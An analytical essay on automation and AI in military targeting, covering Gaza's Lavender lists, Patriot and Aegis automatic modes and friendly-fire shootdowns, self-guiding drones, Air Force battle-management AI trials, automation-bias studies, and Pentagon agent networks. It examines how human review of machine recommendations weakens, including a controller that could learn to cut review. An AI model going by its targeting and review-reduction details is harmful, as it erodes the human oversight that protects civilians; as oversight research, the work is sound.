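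The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. The lecturer described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* also contrasts the denial with Israel's earlier claims to have fought an AI war. But the lecturer, like the IDF, stressed that people make the final decisions.

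### Records that could decide between the accounts

Kingsley's findings suggest that both sides' accounts are partly true. Sixteen soldiers and officials called Lavender a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which fits the IDF's description, though six officers said the databases sometimes held outdated entries. At least eight said the amount of verification varied between units, and three said some units counted a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Units can easily ignore a written rule, particularly when superiors demand more targets each day.

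It is less clear how many people the army killed because Lavender had marked them. One of Abraham's sources said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save munitions. Yet the army reportedly approved the use of the lists about two weeks into the war, and another source said that officers loaded everyone on them into the tracking tools only some weeks later. Both timelines could be true for different units, but the 37,000 figure counts marked people and does not show how many strikes took place.

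The military's own records could resolve most of this. The most useful figure would be the rate at which analysts rejected Lavender's names. If the software was wrong about one name in ten and analysts checked each name independently, they should have rejected roughly 100 in every 1,000. A rejection rate near zero would support Abraham's sources, and a rate near 10% would support the IDF. The system's logs might also show how long analysts had each case open and what evidence they looked at. A dated list of thresholds would show whether the 90% sample applied to the people whom the air force later bombed. Human Rights Watch (2024), which calls Lavender's ratings problematic and risky, has already drawn partly on personal data about Gaza's residents that the military had apparently put online by mistake.

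The military told the Times in December 2024 that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. By then the military was known to have dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and nobody had faced charges.

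## Air defence and self-guiding drones: decisions made before the last step

Officers in Gaza could decide thousands of later cases by setting a score once. Air-defence crews have relied on similar settings for decades, because a missile may arrive before anyone has time to discuss it. They decide in advance what counts as a threat, and a computer applies those criteria to whatever the radar picks up. In Ukraine, small attack drones have brought a related arrangement to ground combat. An operator picks a target through the drone's camera, and software flies the last few hundred metres, even if jamming has cut the operator's connection.

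### From a radar echo to a missile

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces the automation of US air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic attack. By the late 1950s, a network called SAGE combined radar reports into tracks, which are running records of each object's position and heading. SAGE showed operators which defences could reach each object, and the operators ordered the engagements themselves.

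The US Navy's Aegis system now covers the whole sequence. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Computers merge reports from several sensors into one track, then classify it by comparing its speed, height and course with stored descriptions of threats. The ship also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The system ranks the threats, mainly by how soon each could hit something, and operators select a weapon. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says Aegis does all this in seconds.

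Crews choose how much of an engagement to automate. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. In manual mode, its computer recommends firing and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the program picks the target, opens fire and assesses whether the target has been destroyed. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a similar choice for the software that links a ship's radars to its defences. The software can recommend actions to operators, or it can fire, jam and launch decoys without waiting for them.

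Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes its modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's contractors adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there is almost no friendly traffic, but Patriot covers the crowded airspace below. Hawley's early studies found the mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. Crews came home trusting the mode, and the Army later cut their training.

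### What people settle before a target appears

A crew makes its decision about every object that will fit the settings when it switches on an automatic mode. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, uses the term "doctrine" for these settings, which people enter by hand to adjust the ship's automatic reactions. Commanders mark out the zones in which the system may fire. Engineers and staff set the speeds, heights and flight paths that identify each type of threat. Planners set return routes for friendly aircraft and distribute the IFF codes.

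Commanders also set a weapon status. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at objects they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides the chain into 28 functions. Checking the rules of engagement is function 21, just before the order to fire. When an automatic mode is on, people have in effect made that check before function 1, the first detection.

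### How many seconds a veto has

Suppose a missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second comes over a ship's radar horizon 24 kilometres away. It will hit in 80 seconds. If the computer needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track and the interceptor must leave 40 seconds before impact, the captain has 30 seconds to stop the launch. Six missiles arriving together would leave five seconds for each. A missile three times as fast would hit in 27 seconds, so the 40-second launch deadline would pass before it appeared on radar. A close-in gun that opens fire at two kilometres has less than seven seconds to stop even the slower missile.

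According to Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy*, Patriot and Aegis have fully autonomous modes because a salvo can arrive faster than people can respond. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) applied the same logic in a simulation at the Naval Postgraduate School, described in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*. They gave each step a share of the time the incoming threat allowed, left decisions to people when the stress was low, and fully automated them when it was high. This is a sensible way to divide time, but it doesn't deal with a target that is both urgent and ambiguous.

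Crews in real engagements have had a little more time than the calculations suggest. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003, the crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional study, three minutes passed between the system classifying the jet as a missile and the jet's destruction. The two figures need not conflict, because the time to decide ends well before impact.

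### What the Patriot crews could judge in 2003

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer, so they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

The British inquiry found that the stored description covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that it could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. A jet starting its descent matched it. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its pilots did not know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could reach their headquarters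 only by radio through a neighbouring unit and saw little of the wider air picture.

The crew therefore had only the symbol on their display and the lack of a transponder reply to judge by. Waiting would probably have saved the jet, because its flight path was about to change and the system would then have reclassified it. But a crew that waits when the anti-radiation missile is real may die, and this crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence. The British list of causes is longer and more useful, because nearly everything on it happened before the minute in which the crew had to decide.

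Commanders then added a human check by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only for crews to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight the missile turned on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 where the ballistic missile should have been, and hit it, killing the pilot.

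An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and he doubts the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft. The new decision point formally existed, but the person responsible for it did not realise, or did not remember, that lifting the block amounted to an order to fire.

Crews had other reasons for doubt. In press coverage reposted by the AI Incident Database, a reporter recalls false tracks on Patriot screens and a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting at the crew not to shoot. The useful information came from the technician, who was outside the kill chain.

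The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, roughly 4,000 for every enemy missile. Suppose the system mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine true ones, so an operator who doubted every alarm would have been right about four times out of five.

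The actual record was far better than that, with two coalition aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties. But there were only 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was a mistake. The error rate was very low per aircraft but high per engagement because there were so few real targets.

The board found that IFF had performed very poorly, that air-defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic protocol was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war. It asked for more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees with the findings but doubts that this would solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a screen for 24 hours and then understanding a crisis in a minute. He considers a system with a poorly trained crew fully automatic in practice. In Hawley's experience, a "warm body" at the console could satisfy the Pentagon's long-standing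 requirement for "positive human control" of such weapons, which resembles the one in its directive on autonomous weapons. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, adds that training cannot make up for displays that hide what the automation is doing.

Judging by the two shootdowns, better information should have taken priority over adding a standby switch. An operator with a second code or a link to the wider air picture could have recognised the Tornado. The switch gave the battalion another chance to refuse, but no more information about the target.

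After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries then had to ask permission, though there is often no time to do so. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

### Mistakes with a person deciding

In December 2024 the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and the ship shot it down. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile from Yemen's Houthi movement. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship fired two missiles at two jets between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. and targeted a third jet without firing. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

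According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down. Calls to cease fire were either not heard or ignored. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. Investigators held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken together, did not support the shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for shipmates speaking up and insisting.

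The worst case was in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's own data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Trusting the display would have been better than trusting those reports.

Pilots can make the same error. Reuters' *Kuwait mistakenly shoots down three US fighter planes* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s during the Iranian attacks of March 2026, and that all six crew members survived. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but the Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired all three missiles, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). In all these cases, those who fired had little time, and most also lacked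 information.

### How a drone flies the last stretch

The standard attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its operator wears goggles that show the view from its camera and steers it into the target by radio. The radio link is weakest near the target, because jammers protect vehicles and trenches, and hills and buildings come between the drone and its operator as it dives. Many drones used to miss because the video turned to static in the last few seconds.

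Last-stage guidance adds a small computer that processes the camera's images. The operator flies towards the target, places a box around it on the screen and locks on. The software stores the image in the box, finds the same pattern in each new frame, and steers the drone to intercept it. While the radio link works, the operator can usually cancel or choose another target. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues towards the object in the box.

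A basic tracker of this kind follows a patch of the image without classifying what it shows, so if a truck passes behind trees, the tracker may pick up a different truck on the other side. More elaborate versions recognise classes of object, such as tanks, and can find the target again after losing it. Israel's Harpy, by contrast, searches an area for radar signals and dives on a radar that nobody has picked. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-class weapons with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. With the Ukrainian drones, a person has chosen each target, at least as it looked at the moment of lock.

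Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units needed one or two drones for a target that had previously taken eight or nine. These gains explain the demand for the technology. The success rates count hits on the target that the operator selected, so they don't measure how often the selection was right.

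Self-guidance equipment was spreading in 2025 but was not yet typical. That July the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. The kits could lock onto a target from up to one kilometre away, and there were enough for fewer than 2% of the roughly two million drones Ukraine had made in 2024. Other suppliers also make such kits, and the share of drones that carry them has probably grown since.

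### The lost last look

An attack drone flying at a plausible 25 metres a second covers the last kilometre in 40 seconds. That is not much less than the minute the Tornado crew had, but if the drone has lost its link, nobody can veto the strike during that time. In 40 seconds, a person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than 50 metres, enough to leave a house and reach a parked vehicle.

The operator also sees much less detail at lock than at impact. From one kilometre away, a hypothetical camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view covers two kilometres of ground, so each pixel covers about 1.6 metres. An eight-metre truck is five pixels long, and a person standing next to it is less than one pixel wide. From 50 metres, the truck is about 100 pixels long and the person about 20 pixels tall. A zoom lens shows much more detail, but the picture still improves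 as the drone gets closer.

The last look could therefore catch things that nobody could see at lock-on. An operator might notice a red cross on a roof, a child beside a door or a soldier with his hands up. He might see that a tank was a wooden decoy or a wreck from the previous week. He might also recognise a vehicle as his own side's, since Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet designs. There is no public record of how often operators turned away for such reasons, which would be the most useful figure to compare with Bondar's success rates.

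An operator who steers a drone all the way to its target gets a last look before impact, but this check has limits. The final 50 metres take two seconds, and an operator with static on the video is mainly trying to steer. A clear view does not guarantee restraint either. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity with short-range drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region, where the operators could see on video whom they were attacking.

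A second drone often circles above the attack with a better camera and a safer radio link. Its crew can identify the target before the lock and film the result, so in many attacks they have the best remaining view of the target. But once the attacking drone has lost its link, they can only watch, and nobody can carry out the legal duty to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

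Some units avoid radio jamming by flying drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre, which keeps the operator's picture clear until impact. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or snap. A commander who instead buys guidance kits because they are cheaper or lighter gives up the operator's final look at the target by choice, not necessity.

### When an early decision is enough

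The age of a decision matters less than how quickly the facts behind it can change. Air-defence settings can still be right months after someone sets them, because a ballistic missile's typical speed and path don't change from month to month and almost nothing else flies that way. A drone operator's lock can be out of date within seconds, because people move about in the street or field where the target is.

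Air defenders also have some means of picking out civilian aircraft, because airliners follow published routes and answer radio queries, though the USS Vincennes still shot down an airliner in 1988. A farmer's van has no transponder to help a drone's operator identify it as civilian. Of the five integrating judgments, those about lawfulness and military value are largely settled when the target is an incoming missile. All five remain open when the target is a parked truck, and a tracker that holds the truck in its box helps with only one of them, by indicating roughly whether it is still the same object.

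Air defence is not always safer than self-guiding drones. Over Kuwait in 2003, the sky was full of friendly aircraft, but the Patriot crew's settings came from a system designed for a nearly empty sky. When a drone locks on to a moving tank 300 metres away, in a field that civilians left two years ago, the decision to attack has to stay valid for only 12 seconds. That decision is probably safer than the Patriot crew's settings were. The same attack would be much harder to justify in a village where people still live.

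Operators could keep locks short near houses and let a drone complete an attack on its own only in areas that the overhead crew has just searched. Engineers make the less visible choice of whether a drone that loses its target should climb away, dive at the last known position, or look for something similar nearby. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the Pentagon to certify such systems before it awards a contract, so that the military and Congress can review design choices like these. That review may be the last time anyone considers what the drone should do after losing its target.

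## Experiments on people who choose and check with machine help

The Patriot crews in Kuwait and the officers who reviewed Lavender's names had seconds or minutes to accept or reject a machine's output, and most records of how well they did are secret. Experiments avoid part of that problem because their designers can know which answers are right. Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments to measure how fast software can produce attack options. Academic researchers have studied whether people notice when a machine's advice is wrong, though often with students or members of the public as subjects.

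### Splitting battle management into separate decisions

The Air Force calls its series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint tests one decision from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024), the motive for the model was that existing diagrams showed little of the structure within battle management activities, so nobody could measure how well a system performed each part.

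The sprints have concentrated on three decisions. "Perceive actionable entity" means deciding which actions, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying, are possible, permissible and desirable for an object. "Match effectors" means choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. "Generate battle courses of action" means building a plan around that weapon, including any tankers, jamming or escorts it needs. In the truck case, the first decision would be to attack the truck, the second would be which aircraft and bomb to use, and the third would be how to arrange the support.

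Splitting the work this way lets a software company understand one decision and write a tool for it in two weeks, and lets the Air Force test the tool against people doing the same job. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, wants software to do most of the calculation so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions.

The split leaves out doubts about the result of one decision that arise while making another. "Match effectors" starts with an identified target, so a tool could score perfectly by choosing the best bomb for a building that now belongs to a relief agency. Another of the 52 decisions may include rechecking old records, but a test of weapon matching alone would not show whether anyone had done it.

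Separate scores also don't show how errors accumulate. If three tools were each right 95% of the time and made their mistakes independently, all three would be right in only about 86% of cases.

### Speed and errors in the DASH sprints

The first sprint, in April 2025, tested "perceive actionable entity". Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for US and Canadian air battle managers to use in a simulated fight. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how the battle managers first worked through one scenario with their usual equipment and later faced similar scenarios with the new software. The Air Force reported that average decision time fell sevenfold with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working without it and produced three times as many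 valid solutions, with errors "on par" with theirs.

The battle managers did the unaided run first, so they had more practice by the time they used the tools. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could affect the comparison of error rates, where the reported difference was small. The Air Force could have measured the effect of practice by having another crew repeat the exercise with the old equipment.

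In July 2025 six companies and a military team built tools for "match effectors". Reports of the tools' speed differ, and none of the three people quoted here explained why. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. That is 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per option. A battle manager who took part said the work took about ten minutes without the software.

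The number of options is a harder problem. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At five seconds each, a battle manager would need 25 minutes to read the options for one problem, longer than people had taken to write three of their own. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager could read only the top few, but then the ranking would largely determine the choice.

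Some of the options would not have worked. Claude called the errors subtle and, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, gave an example in which the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the sprints, gave a more forgiving explanation in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. In some experiments the Air Force had not given the software any weather data, while a person would consider the weather without being told. Programmers can fix that omission only after somebody notices it, but one company's tool would have gone from about 70% valid recommendations to more than 90% with a single change.

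A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to notice a bad suggestion. The simulations included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers and space systems. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that one battle manager said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. He also said the software helped by suggesting weapons he would not have considered. He may therefore be least able to check the suggestions that help him most.

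### The 97% and 48% figures

The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the most quoted result. Teams built tools to "generate battle courses of action" and worked with American, British and Canadian operators. Ohlund reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) that the software produced options in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

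The comparison is between the best of several machines and typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores in this release, and one operator described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. The scenario involved several services and was "not typically covered in Air Force training", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, so human planners might do better on problems they have trained for. Still, half of their plans failed the standard, which weakens the assumption that human work is a safe baseline.

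The Air Force itself evaluated the options, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. Henley doesn't name the judges, define "viable and tactically valid", link to any data or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force may have scored the plans fairly, but outsiders cannot check the scores, and the programme's managers have an interest in the result.

The published figures also omit the viability rate for plans that people chose after seeing the machines' suggestions, which matters most for a decision point. They only compare people's plans with machines' plans. A battle manager could raise the 97% by spotting bad options or lower it by rejecting good ones.

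The Air Force planned to study the human-machine team as a whole. In its solicitation for the sprint, which BidNet Direct reproduces, it asked how accurate the team's decisions were and how confident the operator was in them. If the staff recorded both, they could compare operators' confidence in the sound options with their confidence in the faulty ones. Equal confidence would be a warning sign of automation bias.

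In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, which connected the three decisions in one workflow using tools from different companies. The experiment could show how an error in one tool's output affects the next tool. When DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the analysis was unfinished and Ohlund had described only early trends in speed and the number of options. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, and could complete five or six with the tool. Another sprint followed in July.

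### When the machine's advice is wrong

The academic experiments test whether people can hold on to a correct judgment when a machine disagrees. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants carried out a simulated drone mission. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, identified it and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer.

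The researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong. Its advice was actually random. Most people still changed their answer when it disagreed, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance. The two experiments, one in a laboratory and the other online, had more than 500 participants in total. Making the robot look more human had little effect.

Participants could not look at the picture again or ask a colleague. Someone with only a faint memory may reasonably give weight to another opinion, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often a trained analyst with the image on her screen would defer to the machine. The participants' position was closer to that of an approver who gets a short brief and has no time to examine the evidence behind it. The participants were also not soldiers, and nobody could die as a result of their answers.

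Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft, received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected respondents' choices.

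If soldiers behave similarly, a short training course could leave operators more trusting than before. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that training causes this. But it does give armed forces a reason to test operators before and after a course, as well as teach them to use the screen.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, told Henley that she had been sceptical of the tools but came to trust them more as she worked with them. The Air Force presented this as progress, which it is if the tools remain accurate, but an officer in Gaza also described growing trust as the reason he dropped his checks. Distrust can do harm too. The War Zone recalls an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him. A good experiment would therefore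 count the sound recommendations that people reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

### How many bad recommendations get through

A reviewer's effect depends on how many recommendations the machine makes, how often they are wrong and what share of the errors the reviewer catches. In a hypothetical case, software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, while one who catches 20% lets 40 through.

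If neither reviewer rejects any sound recommendation, about 1% of the careful reviewer's approvals are wrong, compared with about 4% of the careless reviewer's and 5% of the software's recommendations.

Careful reviewers will also refuse some sound recommendations. If the first reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the 950 sound ones, about 48 refusals will be mistaken and 40 correct, so more than half will be mistaken. A commander who learns this may tell the reviewer to object less often, even though the reviewer prevented 40 bad strikes.

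More recommendations can cancel the benefit of review. If the software makes 5,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, roughly the gain the captain described at MASH, it makes 250 errors. A reviewer who still catches 80% of them misses 50, as many as the 1,000 recommendations contained before review. Unless the unit added staff, the reviewer would also have a fifth of the time for each recommendation, so the catch rate would probably fall.

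Better software doesn't by itself stop errors from getting past the reviewer. Suppose the software's error rate drops from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer, seeing fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches 20% of them instead of 80%. In 1,000 cases, the number of errors that pass falls only from 10 to 8, because the reviewer's reduced attention offsets most of the software's improvement.

The reviewer also needs information that reveals the error. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are visible in the picture, such as a bus labelled as a launcher, and the other 20 come from old records that look correct on the screen. A reviewer who catches 80% of the visible errors stops 24 and lets 26 through. Adding a second reviewer with the same skill and the same screen would reduce that to about 21. Giving the first reviewer the date of each record and time to make a telephone call would instead reduce it to 16, if this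 exposed half of the errors from old records.

### Letting conditions set the amount of review

People cannot examine everything equally well, so some researchers propose varying the amount of review. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, at the US Army War College, give the most detailed version in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. To keep thousands of detections from waiting for an analyst, they propose a controller, a program that decides how many steps a person must verify. It uses the software's confidence in a detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial.

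At the maximum level, a person verifies the output of every stage before the target moves on. At the minimum level, software runs every stage before the final validation and authorisation, which is always a human decision. At the moderate level, a person steps in if the confidence score or the estimate of unintended harm fails a strict threshold.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four combinations of these categories therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule for each combination assigns a level of review, scored 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If the four rules give scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the weighted average is 0.5 and the target gets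 moderate review. An average below 0.25 would mean minimum review, and one above 0.75 would mean maximum review.

Gradual categories keep a tiny change in one input from switching the system directly from one rule to another, but the final cut-offs bring back some of that abruptness. For example, suppose a detection counts entirely as high confidence, and the rules require moderate review when risk tolerance is low and minimum review when it is moderate. At a tolerance of 33, the average is exactly 0.25 and the target gets moderate review. If the commander raises the tolerance slightly, every such target gets minimum review.

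Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander's tolerance for risk to stay constant for some time. They suggest accepting less risk in a dense city and more in open country or when friendly troops are about to be overrun. But a single mission can include both a launcher in a field and a truck beside a warehouse, and the same setting would apply to both. Lowrance and colleagues mention the likelihood of civilian harm as one of the additional inputs the design allows. That forecast would help if the records behind it were up to date.

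Whether varying the length of review saves lives depends mainly on whether confidence scores identify the errors. The Army's hopes for Maven imply 72 seconds per target, so reviewing 1,000 targets would take 20 hours. The same 20 hours would give 200 targets six minutes each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and that a short review catches 20% of errors and a long one 80%. This leaves aside the final authorisation, which every target still receives.

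Short reviews of all 1,000 targets let 40 errors through. If analysts instead spend their time on the 200 targets with the lowest confidence, and those contain 30 of the errors, they catch 24 and let 26 through. If the errors are unrelated to confidence, those 200 targets contain only about 10 of them, so the analysts catch eight and let 42 through, slightly more than with short reviews of every target.

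Confidence scores can be informative for a blurred vehicle in a satellite picture, but they are much less useful for an old record, because a classifier can correctly identify a building whose users have since changed. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on pictures unlike their training data, such as winter pictures of half-hidden targets after training on summer images. A classifier may still give such a picture a high score, and the controller would then send the target forward with less review.

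The paper also suggests that a later version could learn how much review to require by being rewarded or penalised according to whether people had corrected its past decisions. If a reviewer caught 10 of 50 errors, the program would count the other 40 as successes. It would tend to reduce review where reviewers were already missing the most. Independent checks of a random sample would give it a better signal, as long as the checkers had more information than the original reviewers.

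In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, retired Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi argues instead that doctrine should specify the decision points at which a human must intervene. Fixed points are slower, but a commander under pressure cannot remove them by changing a setting. A force could combine the two approaches by requiring someone to check a current image and the occupants of any building before approving a strike, while using a controller for vehicles in open country. The slow check would then apply only to targets that usually stay where they are.

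Lowrance and colleagues list experiments with their controller as future work. They recommend that analysts search some sensor data without any prompts from the AI, to find targets it has missed. These searches could also test how well the reviewers perform. Airport security services test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans and recording whether the screeners notice them.

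### The untested part of the kill chain

None of these experiments tests whether a trained crew would stop an attack because of information that only another office has. The sprints use simulated fights with an identified enemy. Holbrook's participants had to tell civilians from enemies from memory, with nobody to consult. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents identified aircraft, which is one part of the fix step. No published result covers a month of long shifts, a superior who wants more targets, or an enemy who has learned to fool the software.

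The Air Force could test much of this at the Las Vegas centre where it runs the sprints. It could plant a known share of faulty recommendations in the three-decision workflow, including some with outdated records that only one member of another team could correct. Some crews would have two minutes for each recommendation and others ten. Assessors who did not know each crew's conditions would count the bad strikes approved, the sound ones refused and the calls made to the other team. Comparing these crews with crews working without software would show whether the tools gave people more time to consult each other or only more targets to approve.

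## Language-model agents in the middle of the chain

In the Air Force and university experiments, the designers decided when a person would see the machine's suggestion. With an agent, that timing depends on the model's output unless the designers have built in a mandatory stop. The Pentagon wants agents throughout the kill chain, but most of what it has publicly described so far is software that reads, sorts and writes for people.

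### The Pentagon's plans and the drone-tasking prize

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) listed seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. One of them, Agent Network, covers agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). That range includes almost everything between a commander's first objectives and the strike.

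Agent Network launched on 25 June. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, it will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where targets will appear. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Whether that is true depends on what "select" means, because to offer a commander three options, the agents must already have picked one development out of thousands as worth attention.

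Other numbers are larger but less relevant to strikes. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 agents. His examples were searching federal law and answering questions about the law of armed conflict. These are mostly office tasks, but an officer who asks an agent a legal question may not call a lawyer, who would probably have asked about the target. About 30,000 people, or one user in 40, had received training on the platform.

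Staff can also build their own agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official was enthusiastic about this but expected governing all the agents to be nearly impossible.

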